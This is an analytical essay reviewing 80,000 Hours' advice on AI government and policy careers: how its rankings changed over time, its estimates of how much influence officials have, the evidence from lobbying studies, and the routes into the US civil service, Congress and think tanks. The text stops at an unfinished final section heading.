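# 80,000 Hours' advice on government and policy careers in AI

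## What the path is and how its ranking has changed

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). The organisation publishes a career guide and reviews of particular jobs, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one to one. It developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to help others most. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. 80,000 Hours disclosed this funding in a footnote to *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, published in August 2024. The footnote was attached to a reading list that included the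 foundation's own post on the AI governance talent it would like to see.

80,000 Hours has long recommended a career path it calls "Government and policy in an area relevant to a top problem". According to its *Starter guide* (2022), people on this path look for policies that would reduce the most serious global problems, and help get governments to put them into practice. The path therefore includes both analysts who draft proposals and officials who turn them into working rules. The definition does not specify a country, employer or problem, so it covers a pandemic planner in London as well as a congressional aide who works on AI. The advice on AI is narrower, and most of it now concerns the United States.

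### How 80,000 Hours compares careers

In 2022, 80,000 Hours compared careers on four factors: how pressing the problem is, how effective the chosen solution is, how much leverage the job gives, and personal fit. A problem is pressing if it is large, neglected and solvable. Leverage is the money, labour or authority that a person can direct at the solution. The factors multiply, so a path twice as good as another on all four would do sixteen times as much good. In the 2026 career guide chapter *Which careers help the most people?*, 80,000 Hours combines the solution's effectiveness and the job's leverage into one factor, the size of a person's contribution.

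80,000 Hours defines personal fit as the ratio between how productive a person would be in a job over the long term and the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Total impact is the average impact of the option multiplied by that ratio.

This matters for every ranking, because 80,000 Hours ranks paths as if everyone fitted them equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that the average job in AI policy does 20% more good than the average job in technical research. Someone who would be average in policy but 50% more productive than their peers in research would still do more good in research (1.5 against 1.2). None of the rankings gives the size of the gap between one place and the next, so readers cannot tell how much better their fit must be to justify choosing a lower-ranked path. 80,000 Hours bases the rankings on interviews with experts, academic literature and its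 experience of advising people, rather than on measurement. It wrote in 2022 that it was rarely more than about 70% confident in its answers and that its positions often changed every couple of years. Its advice was for graduates in rich, mostly English-speaking countries who want doing good to be the main focus of their careers, and it aimed its lists of top paths at unusually high achievers.

AI policy's ranking depends heavily on how important 80,000 Hours considers AI as a problem. 80,000 Hours gives heavy weight to future generations, so it treats any risk of human extinction or permanent collapse as more important than almost anything else. In 2022 it cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if machines came to outperform people in most jobs. It also estimated that research on aligning AI with human values received under $100 million a year,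 about a hundredth of the spending on pandemic prevention. AI then shared the top tier of problems with engineered pandemics, global priorities research and building effective altruism. On its current homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, 80,000 Hours puts AI ahead of the rest, as the source of "the world's most serious and urgent challenges". A reader who rejects that judgement has little reason to defer to where 80,000 Hours ranks AI policy on any of its lists.

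80,000 Hours focuses on governments because, it argues, only they can make and enforce regulation or conduct foreign policy. No charity or company could make a treaty on AI with China, for example. It also estimates how much public money each official influences. *AI policy in the US government*, its 2026 review, argues for government work on the grounds that the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain fall under American federal law. The review also cautions against regulation for its own sake. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl drove the increase. This example supports the claim that badly aimed laws can fail, but it is weaker evidence that talented newcomers would have aimed them better. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political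 skills* relies on a similar inference when it concludes that people who build the right skills can create change, provided they use their influence well and avoid causing harm.

### The jobs

The federal executive branch employs civil servants and political appointees. Civil servants are career staff who stay when the administration changes and mostly carry out policy. Political appointees are chosen by the White House, usually belong to the president's party, and leave with the administration; they have more say over strategy. Both work in departments such as Commerce, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards and whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on chips. The Executive Office of the President is smaller and harder to enter. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, its Office of Management and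 Budget oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, and its National Security Council coordinates security policy across departments.

In Congress, personal staff work for one member, on anything from constituents' problems to a portfolio of policy areas. Committee staff work for a legislative committee, specialise in the subjects under its jurisdiction and take a larger part in writing bills. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan.

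Think-tank researchers work outside government and give it analysis and proposals. Many people move between think tanks and government, and 80,000 Hours treats a junior think-tank job as good career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that improve later options) for someone who wants to end up in Congress or an agency. Contractors such as RAND, which does much of its research for federal agencies, have a similar role. State governments offer their own versions of most of these jobs.

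### From 2018 to 2025

80,000 Hours set out the modern form of its advice on 12 August 2018 in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*. It recommended five broad categories of career and expected almost every graduate to find at least one good option among them. The categories were research, government and policy, effective nonprofits, using an unusual strength, and, if none of those fit, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It also recommended ten extremely competitive "priority paths", its label for careers in which the right person could do an especially large amount of good.

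In 2018, "AI policy and strategy" was listed first among the ten paths, and AI safety technical research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended, was second. It is unclear whether this order was a ranking. The summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, numbers both the paths and the categories but gives no rule for the order of the paths. The first-place listing is therefore only weak evidence that the organisation thought policy was the better of the two.

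In 2019, Niel Bowerman, then at 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* that "a significant number of people" should prepare to work on US federal policy towards the long-term effects of AI. The article drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and several others. These conversations are a reasonable basis for describing how Washington works, but a weak one for judging how much a newcomer would achieve there, since people who have made careers in government are not a random sample of those who tried.

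80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2021) still listed government and policy as one of five broad categories. By April 2022, 80,000 Hours had added a sixth category, communication, and explicitly ranked the priority paths "roughly in terms of impact", with personal fit held constant. Technical research came first, and AI policy, listed as "Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation", came second. This may not have been a demotion, since the 2018 order may not have been a ranking.

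The second-place ranking is still a little puzzling. The career review of the same name, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, describes the work of AI policy experts as "equally important" as technical work and more neglected. By 80,000 Hours' own criteria, that should favour policy unless it was harder to make progress on, and the 2022 list gave no explanation.

The same list ranked AI policy highly, but not all government and policy work. It included congressional staffing as a way to build career capital, and think-tank research as an option for people with an especially good fit. It placed policy work on problems other than AI and biological risk among the under-researched options, and 80,000 Hours' *Policy careers focused on other pressing global issues* still treats that work as under-researched.

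Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in response. In its 2023 review, condensed for the Forum as *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, it noted new openings for policy but also "a lot of uncertainty" about which strategies would be best. In July 2023 it revised Bowerman's article under the title *Working in US AI policy*. The revision added "potentially catastrophic risks" to the 2019 text's discussion of AI's long-term effects.

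80,000 Hours has clearly reversed its ranking once, in August 2024, when it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list and technical research down to second. It did so partly because it saw more jobs in policy and thought governments were readier to act. The change was smaller than the phrase "top of our list" suggests, because the two paths only swapped adjacent places and the boundary between them was, according to 80,000 Hours, blurry enough for some work to fit under either heading. It also said technical research would "easily be many people's best option".

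The order stayed the same through 2025, when 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus. In September it still ranked eleven paths by expected impact, with AI governance first and technical research second. Congressional work had moved up from the career-capital section to a second, unranked group of paths. In November a new article on the US AI policy landscape replaced Bowerman's as the main guide to where in Washington to work.

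### The 2026 list

By June 2026 the ranking had gone. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* presents 24 paths, six of which carry the label "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on AI risk)
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance

Two of the six are in politics and policy. One is technical governance, which applies technical knowledge to designing, testing or enforcing AI policy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, its main prerequisite is a quantitative background, which need not be at the research frontier. The other is US electoral politics, which covers running for office and working on campaigns. 80,000 Hours published its review of this path, *US electoral politics*, on 18 March 2026. AI policy in the US government, AI policy and strategy research, and congressional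 staffing are on the list without the label.

The six labelled paths come first, but within each group the order is alphabetical, with paths that still lacked a finished guide at the end. That is why AI policy in the US government appears next to last. The list therefore doesn't show that ordinary government work has fallen from first place to somewhere below sixth. AI safety technical research, which had held first or second place on every ranked list since 2022, has no label either.

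80,000 Hours divided the path that had ranked first and began splitting its general review of AI governance into separate guides. In June, the entries for technical governance, policy research and US government work all still linked to the old review while the new guides were being prepared. By August, all three guides were in the site index, alongside the general review. Only one of the three parts carries the label, so no single entry on the 2026 list corresponds to the path that came first in 2025.

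80,000 Hours does not define "key bottleneck" on the list. In 2018 it told readers to pick a problem, identify the key bottlenecks to progress on it, and look for careers that relieve them. If the label uses the phrase in that sense, it marks the paths where the organisation thinks more people are most needed. A path can have a high average impact without being short of good applicants. The reviews of technical governance and US government work both give the verdict "Recommended", with the same explanation that for someone well suited the career may be the best way to have a social impact. The US government review also describes the implementation of policy as "often a bigger bottleneck" than the supply of good ideas, which seems inconsistent with that path's lack of the label.

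The label is a modest reason to look at technical governance first for someone who would do equally well there and in a congressional office, but not for someone clearly better suited to one of them.

In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board still linked to the broad path under its old title, "Government and policy in an area relevant to a top problem", but the article's former address now leads to the review of AI policy in the US government.

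## How much influence a government job gives

80,000 Hours' case for government work is an argument about scale and delegation:

1. Governments control very large budgets and make rules that everyone in the country has to follow.
2. The people at the top don't have time to supervise the detail.
3. People below them therefore decide much of it, and some of those people are quite junior.
4. So a capable person in one of these jobs can do a lot of good, even by slightly improving what the government was going to do anyway.

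Senior people can't supervise everything. 80,000 Hours counts 535 members of Congress and about 4,000 political appointees. If they divided the $6.4 trillion federal budget equally, each would oversee more than $1 billion a year. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff did 95% of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. A civil servant in Britain told 80,000 Hours that she settled the use of £250 million during a Treasury spending review by persuading senior officials, while ministers looked only at larger sums.

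Kennedy's figure is better evidence that staff do the work than that they decide the outcome, since a staffer who drafts a whole bill may still be drafting what the member asked for. 80,000 Hours thinks staff have most freedom when a politician wants change but doesn't care enough to manage it closely, when the goal is vague, or when small details have large consequences. It also admits that many of the civil servants it talks to don't feel they have much influence.

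### The budget estimate

80,000 Hours estimates this influence by dividing the $1.7 trillion of discretionary federal spending, which Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels of government. The headcounts date from around October 2023. The last column below shows how much it would be worth if each person made their share of the budget 1% more effective.

| Group | People | Budget per person per year | Value of a 1% improvement |
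|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $46,000 |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $1.42 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $4.25 million |

The 1% is a guess. *Policy-oriented government jobs*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the British civil service, suggests that a talented civil servant might improve spending by 1–10%, but says this is based on rough impressions. For the average federal employee in Washington, that range would be worth $46,000 to $460,000 a year.

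The bigger problem is that an average budget doesn't measure how much one person can change. Each row of the table divides up the same $1.7 trillion, so an appointee, the executives below and their staff all get credit for the same money. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this double-counting, and guesses that the method greatly overestimates the influence of junior people and underestimates that of senior people. Much of the total also has little to do with AI, since the United States spends nearly $1 trillion a year on its military.

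A better estimate would multiply the budget by the share the person has a real say over, and then by how much better they spend it than the next candidate would have. Suppose a senior executive has a real say over a tenth of their $142 million and spends that tenth 1% better. The gain is $142,000 a year, compared with $1.42 million if the 1% applied to the whole budget. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they need an "edge" over the typical official, but its table has no column for it.

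### The odds of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours tells motivated graduates of top universities that they have a significant chance of reaching a high level in government. As support, it says that about 1 in 30 federal employees in Washington belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service. That ratio seems to come from dividing 370,000 employees by 12,000, but the 12,000 includes political appointees. The Senior Executive Service has only about 8,000 members, which would make the ratio about 1 in 46.

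It is tempting to multiply the chance of promotion by the budget of a senior official, but this adds nothing to the estimate:

$1.7 trillion ÷ 12,000 × (12,000 ÷ 370,000) = $1.7 trillion ÷ 370,000 = $4.6 million

The 12,000 cancels out, leaving the Washington average from the table. Adding something to that average for the chance of promotion would count the same money twice.

A ratio of headcounts also differs from a newcomer's chance of ever reaching a senior job. Suppose people stay for 30 years and those who reach the top spend their last ten years there. If 1 in 30 employees is senior at any given time, then about 1 in 10 will become senior. But many people leave early, which lowers the odds for someone just starting. 80,000 Hours estimates that a graduate entrant in Britain takes about 15 years to reach even the bottom of the senior civil service.

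80,000 Hours' estimates of the odds of reaching elected office vary even more. It gives a congressional staffer "something like a 1 in 40 chance" of being elected to Congress, while its *Congressional staffing* gives a random former staffer a 1 in 330 chance. The longer odds cover all former staffers, including those who never wanted to run, and 80,000 Hours notes that those who want to run would have a better chance. That could explain some of the eightfold gap, but 80,000 Hours doesn't reconcile the two figures. I would be wary of using either in a career plan.

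### What a congressional staffer can change

For congressional staff, 80,000 Hours relies less on averages and more on individual cases. Government employees told it of several times when a single staffer on an appropriations committee, which allocates money to agencies, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior official thought that an extra $100 million for an excellent government programme was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising work outside government. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates, based on one interview, that a foundation's grantmaking officer can influence at most $10–20 million a year.

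The foundation figure is annual, while the $100 million is what a staffer moved on one occasion, and 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how often such occasions arise. A foundation officer who influences $15 million a year directs $150 million in a decade. A staffer who moves $100 million once in that decade has, at the official's exchange rate, done the equivalent of directing $50 million. The staffer has more influence only if this happens several times, or if the money goes to something much better. It also matters where the money came from, because funding one programme may mean cutting another.

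80,000 Hours based the staffing guide on books, a few academic studies and conversations with four people (a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees). In one of the studies, a 2015 doctoral dissertation, Sara Hagedorn found that even the most junior staff developed policy ideas and took them to the member they worked for. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that Hagedorn counted any influence on any policy, however minor, and interviewed only personal staff, who may overestimate their own importance. The large sums above concern committee staff, whom she did not interview.

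### The lobbying studies

80,000 Hours also relies on two studies of lobbyists who used to work in government, many of them as congressional staff. It reasons that if these lobbyists are influential because of relationships they built in Congress, people who still work there should have at least as much influence.

*Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) describes one of the studies, which comes from a project led by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner. The researchers drew a random sample of 98 federal policy issues from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed over 300 people who were trying to influence the outcomes. They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together. The side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63% of the time. The side with more high-level allies in government, such as White House officials or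 party leaders in Congress, won 78% of the time.

A 63% success rate is modest evidence, partly because the sample is small. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) could compare the two sides' resources on at most 65 of the same 98 issues in *Does Money Buy Power?*. If the 63% comes from a similar number of issues, that is about 41 wins and 24 losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Leech and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the number of former officials on a side and its success.

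We can learn even less from the project about current staff. Leech and colleagues counted committee leaders' staff as "mid-level" allies, along with the leaders themselves, cabinet officials and senior appointees in departments. Sides with more of these allies won 60% of the time, but we can't separate the staff's contribution from their bosses'. These allies may also have joined sides that were already likely to win. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that officials tend to take up causes that already have strong backing, because they want to spend their time on fights they can win.

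Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, better isolated the value of a relationship by measuring what happened to lobbyists' revenue when a senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before but had lost the contact. Their revenue fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger for more senior senators. According to an extract from the working paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also fell sharply in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that clients were leaving for some other reason.

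This is good evidence that clients pay for access to powerful senators. It doesn't show that the access changed any laws, or that a serving staffer could change them. If anything, it suggests that much of a staffer's influence comes from the member and is lost when the member leaves.

Newer research is a little more relevant. McKay and Lazarus (2023) studied earmarks (sums that Congress directs to named recipients) for more than 5,000 American colleges and universities over 12 years. They described their work as the first direct analysis of how former members of Congress and congressional staff who become lobbyists affect the content of enacted laws.

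Shepherd and You studied staff before they left Congress. They argue that staff who hope to become lobbyists work harder on legislation to show what they can do, according to Political Science Now's *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry*. In one example, a congressman's legislative effectiveness score fell and the number of bills he sponsored dropped from seven to four, though his committee positions had barely changed. Shepherd and You suggest that his staff's earlier efforts to impress lobbying firms may explain the difference. This evidence is more relevant than lobbyists' incomes because it concerns what serving staff produce. But it measures legislative output, which can include bad bills.

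Even experienced people with plenty of money usually fail to change policy. In their book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and his co-authors found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to do so. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an 85% probability that lobbyists can shift policy by providing information. But its author found almost no published studies with null results, and advises against taking any numerical estimate of the effect from the literature. I think that advice applies at least as strongly to estimates of how much government staff influence policy.

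### From budgets to rules

80,000 Hours' best-known example of a junior official with great influence is Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960. A month later she received her first drug to review, thalidomide. The manufacturer put considerable pressure on her, but she insisted on more rigorous testing. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, only 17 of them born in the United States.

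The case proves that a new, mid-level official can have an enormous effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because 80,000 Hours chose it for its outcome. To learn more, we would need to know what another reviewer would have done with the same application, and how many reviewers delayed drugs that turned out to be safe and useful. The organisation's interviews have a similar weakness. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could give an example of a large positive impact, and a few described moving billions of dollars to better uses. 80,000 Hours says it has not vetted these stories.

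Kelsey's power came from her position in an approval process and from a loose standard that left officials to decide how much evidence of safety to require. An official working on AI would have comparable power only where developers needed permission to release a system.

This is why budget figures are a poor guide to influence in AI policy, where most of the effect comes through rules. Making the Bureau of Industry and Security's own spending 1% more efficient would matter far less than closing a loophole in its chip export controls. 80,000 Hours calls budgets a proxy for only one form of impact. Budgets are still relevant, since 80,000 Hours argues that the appropriations committees, which fund AI research and the agencies, matter more for AI policy than people often realise.

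A single sentence in a bill can have effects far out of proportion to anyone's budget. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* gives the example of Terry Dawson, an adviser to the House Science Committee, who apparently persuaded its chair to include a requirement in a 1991 bill that NASA investigate how to detect and deflect asteroids. The resulting programme now tracks the vast majority of the asteroids it was set up to find. This is another example chosen because it succeeded, but it suggests that an estimate for AI would need to include the chance that a staffer changes the text, the chance that the change survives and is enforced, and the difference it then makes. 80,000 Hours doesn't put numbers on any of these for AI, so the value of a policy job could be far above the budget estimate or close to zero.

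Public attention probably reduces a staffer's freedom. The same review finds, with 65% confidence, that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't following, and 80,000 Hours warns that opponents will counter more of an official's moves in a politicised area. AI is no longer obscure. In a poll cited by 80,000 Hours, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate it. An individual may therefore have more say over how a standard defines a dangerous capability than over whether Congress regulates AI.

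### The risk of doing harm

All of these estimates assume that influence does good. 80,000 Hours warns that work in the US government carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work in AI governance.

One danger is that AI safety becomes a partisan cause. If voters and politicians associate it with one ideological camp, the other side has an easy reason to dismiss it. People on this path can't avoid the problem entirely, because nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan. Another danger is that a law requiring developers to run weak safety tests could falsely persuade the public that the risks are under control, and so reduce the pressure for better tests.

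Officials can also block technology that would have been very useful. This harm is hard to notice, since the people who would have benefited may never know what they missed. And mistakes in government tend to last, because reversing a harmful policy means going through the same slow institutions again, whereas a think tank can correct a misguided report fairly easily.

Even a moderate risk of harm makes a large difference to the estimates. If an official makes things better 60% of the time and worse 40% of the time, and the successes and mistakes are equally large, the net benefit is a fifth of what it would be if every decision were right. If the official is right half the time, the net benefit is zero at any level of seniority.

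80,000 Hours replies that somebody has to fill these jobs, and that the world will probably be better off if more altruistic people do. I find this only partly convincing. Good intentions help when the main problem is that officials don't care enough, but much less when well-meaning experts disagree about which policy would reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours concedes that talented, well-meaning people can still do harm in government, and that anyone who takes this path must be comfortable not knowing whether their work is doing good.

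It advises readers to rule out, where possible, anything that might have a large negative effect, to build expertise and learn from others in the field, and to take on projects that match their abilities and influence. It also suggests keeping friends who will give honest criticism, which gets harder to find with seniority. This is sensible, but a newcomer who follows it will defer to more experienced colleagues on most important questions, and so will have less of the early influence that made the job attractive.

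## Choosing and entering a route: civil service, Congress or think tank

Non-citizens are ineligible for many of these jobs, regardless of personal fit. Most US federal posts require citizenship. Some congressional offices hire green card holders (permanent residents), though 80,000 Hours warns that not being a citizen makes these hard-to-get jobs even harder to get. Many think tanks take non-citizens, as do election campaigns.

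Only citizens can hold a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. Most White House jobs need one, as do many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. The background investigation can take from a few months to more than a year. Current illegal drug use, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it, generally disqualifies an applicant. Past use or worrying foreign ties can also count against an applicant, so a student who might want a national security job in five years should think about this now.

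Most of the work happens in person in Washington, DC. People who can't move there can look at state governments, where jobs are less competitive and laws pass faster. 80,000 Hours favours California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York enacted similar rules in January 2026. However, Congress can override such laws, and in June 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on some of them.

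Party ties are the easiest constraint to acquire by accident. A donation or an internship can shut someone out of many jobs with the other party, and 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* adds that even joining a partisan student group can matter for heavily vetted roles. It makes sense for anyone who hasn't chosen a party to decide whether they want one before making even a small donation to a candidate.

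### The civil service

An agency official might write export rules, run a research programme or manage a defence contract. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, test what advanced AI models can do. The application process is opaque, with strict formatting requirements, and applicants often wait months for a reply.

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence over AI policy, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior position. The structure of American government makes this worse, because the political appointees who set strategy often come from Congress or think tanks, and civil servants who have waited years for promotion can end up reporting to them.

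The advice has exceptions for people who are already fairly senior in government or have a lot of relevant experience from outside it. A policy master's, law degree or PhD can also let someone start at a higher grade.

80,000 Hours is more favourable about Britain, where career officials hold nearly every post below the ministers, including the top job in each department. A graduate may spend part of the first few years in a minister's office, sitting in on meetings. 80,000 Hours estimates that it takes about four years to get from a graduate scheme to Grade 7, a middle-management grade, though reaching the senior civil service takes much longer. Most people work about 40 hours a week, and junior officials can often move between policy areas. Several interviewees described the conformist, hierarchical culture as a drawback. Parts of this profile are old, so applicants may want to check the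 current state of the Fast Stream, the main graduate scheme, which the government paused for 2023.

Some British civil servants go further and argue that officials achieve far more than outside campaigners. Officials draft the laws, write the speeches and recommend whom ministers should meet, and ministers nearly always accept their recommendations. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because officials shape their recommendations around what the minister already wants. The argument is more convincing for a new subject like AI, where officials may write the first options that anyone in government considers. It also fits Britain better than the United States, where members of Congress often add clauses to bills at the request of outsiders.

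Closeness to ministers also creates conflicts for people who joined to follow the evidence. Ministers answer to voters and change jobs often, so plans rarely extend beyond five years. Departments must also cover trade, immigration and much else, even if an official strongly believes AI matters more. An official who quietly obstructs a bad policy breaks the civil service code, while one who resigns will probably be replaced by someone who carries it out. The civil service is a poor fit for anyone who would find this intolerable.

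National security posts offer more direct authority over military AI, intelligence and diplomacy. 80,000 Hours is inconsistent about the Department of Defense. *The US AI policy landscape* lists it among especially promising places to work, while the newer review of government jobs warns of significant potential for harm there and says 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many of the department's roles. Judging the post makes more sense than judging the department, since testing whether an autonomous weapon is reliable is very different work from getting it into service sooner. People rarely start their careers at the National Security Council, since most White House staff first spend years in Congress, an agency or a think tank.

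### Federal hiring since 2025

The case against starting in an entry-level US civil service job has become stronger since 2025. DeSilver (2026) found in *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* that 348,219 people left federal employment in 2025 and only 116,912 joined, 55.6% fewer than joined the year before. The Commerce Department lost 13.8% of its staff, Energy 15.1% and State 19.1%.

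New staff were hit hardest. The share of employees with less than two years' service fell from 16.2% to 10.3%. Some of that fall reflects the drop in hiring, but dismissals and resignations also contributed. *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that probationary employees left at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole.

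The administration is now trying to recruit young people again, especially those with technical skills. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set a target for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers. It also told agencies to reserve jobs for specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (2026). One program, Tech Force, hires software and data engineers for two years. Most recruits start at about $130,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

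Results so far are modest. OPM wanted 1,000 Tech Force recruits by the end of March 2026 but had hired about 300 by August. More than 19,500 technology employees left the government in 2025, and Nextgov/FCW reports that agencies withdrew job offers from many students on a federal cybersecurity scholarship. In November 2026, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) described the head of OPM and the transportation secretary urging students in Texas to consider federal careers despite the cuts.

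Low interest could make these jobs easier to get, but they are less secure than they used to be. PolitiFact reports that a rule called Schedule Policy/Career was completed in February 2026 and was due to take effect that March. The rule makes career officials in policy-influencing posts easier to dismiss, which weakens one of the main reasons to accept slow promotion.

The Presidential Management Fellowship, for decades the best-known way into an agency for people with advanced degrees, no longer exists. President Trump ordered its closure in February 2025. OPM cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists, and in August its *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) removed the fellowship's regulations. The Pathways internships and Recent Graduates Program remain. 80,000 Hours' advice on the fellowship is therefore out of date, though *AI policy and strategy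 research* still lists it and an older guide to congressional staffing recommends it over most jobs in Congress.

A new official should worry if they haven't worked on a relevant policy after two years, or if they can only be promoted into vacancies that the agency has no money to fill.

### Congress

A new graduate usually starts on the personal staff of one member of Congress and tries to move to a committee later. The first year or so is mostly phone calls, letters and constituents' problems. One former intern told 80,000 Hours that he spent much of 2004–05 opening the mail, so that nobody more important would be exposed if a letter contained anthrax.

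After one or two years, staff can often move into legislative work, where they meet lobbyists and agencies, develop proposals and advise the member how to vote. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. That is a better outcome than is typical, but it is much faster than advancement in the civil service.

Any degree is acceptable, but contacts matter a great deal because many offices hire from their own networks without advertising. 80,000 Hours says that 20–30 informal coffee meetings aren't unusual for someone trying to get hired. It helps to consider a member's committees as well as their party, since working for a committee's chair makes a later job with that committee more likely. The Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and House Science committees handle important parts of AI policy. The House Judiciary subcommittee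 with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name mostly deals with copyright and patents.

Julie Chon's career shows how indirect the way in can be, since she got into policy through campaign work rather than her expertise in finance. After six years in finance, she volunteered for John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign and befriended two of his speechwriters. They helped her get a job with the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, which led to a policy job where she met the man who later hired her onto the Senate Banking Committee. There she used her expertise to help shape the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis.

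The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees and decide which bills come up for a vote. The majority party also gets more committee staff, so Democrats will be hiring while many Republican staffers lose their jobs.

There is no good estimate of how many jobs will turn over in 2027. Federal News Network's *Post-election exodus* (2010) gives an idea of the turnover after a heavy defeat. It cites a Politico estimate that up to 1,800 Democratic staff would be laid off after the party lost at least 60 seats in 2010.

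Some of the new work for Democrats will be investigation. Before the election, the law firm King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here What To Expect in Congressional Oversight* predicted that a Democratic House would bring teams of investigators to examine the administration and private companies. Those jobs will mostly suit people with experience. Newcomers have a better chance in junior jobs, because new members have whole offices to fill and staff who move up to committees leave vacancies.

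Republicans face a harder job market in Congress because they are competing with experienced colleagues for fewer jobs. Unlike Democrats, they can also seek political appointments in agencies, since their party holds the White House until January 2029. Minority staff still gain useful experience, and may be in the majority after the next election.

People in Congress rarely switch parties, and control of the House can change every two years, so a party's hiring this winter is a poor reason to choose it.

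Campaign work remains a way into politics, though anyone starting now has missed the midterms, which leaves state races or the 2028 elections. 80,000 Hours points out that campaigns require no particular credentials, give beginners a lot of responsibility and often lead to a job with the winner. But most campaigns lose, the pay is low, and the job may require moving to another state. 80,000 Hours also warns of "value drift", in which people come to care more about their party's success than about the problem that brought them into politics.

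Burnout is a serious risk in Congress too. Staff commonly work more than 60 hours a week when it is in session, and they lose their jobs if their member loses re-election. In a 2013 survey, 80% of congressional staff said they were satisfied with their jobs, but that figure leaves out those who had already quit. Staff who still have no legislative work after two years should start looking for another office, as should those whose member has no relevant committee seat and little chance of getting one.

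### Think tanks

Think-tank researchers read, write reports and brief policymakers, who rarely have time to study a question in depth. The briefings matter at least as much as the reports. Junior staff may also organise events and write notes for senior colleagues, which is good preparation for working in government.

80,000 Hours' main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Few policymakers were interested when CSET began its AI work in 2019, but its researchers studied export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. Once AI development sped up and the government needed expertise, they had research to offer. They testified to Congress on how useful hardware controls might be, and CSET's founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president.

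The CSET case supports starting work on a subject before it becomes fashionable. It is weaker evidence about a junior researcher's prospects, because the founding director, Jason Matheny, had already run the intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation. 80,000 Hours also chose the case because of how it turned out, as it did with the thalidomide case.

Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may be useless. Results take a long time. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is hard to tell whether a particular paper made any difference or whether the policy was a good one. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center think tank, said most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments adopted their proposals.

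For a beginner, career capital is often the better reason to take a think tank job. Researchers can sometimes follow their boss into a new administration, though administrations recruit from think tanks that share their views.

Research experience is the most important qualification, and some posts require a master's or PhD. People can test their fit without a big commitment by writing a response to existing work, publishing it on a blog and asking researchers for criticism. If a month or so passes without progress or encouraging feedback, 80,000 Hours suggests they stop working alone and look for a fellowship or degree with proper supervision. For people already in the job, a growing list of publications that nobody in government has asked about is a bad sign.

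### Getting there in time

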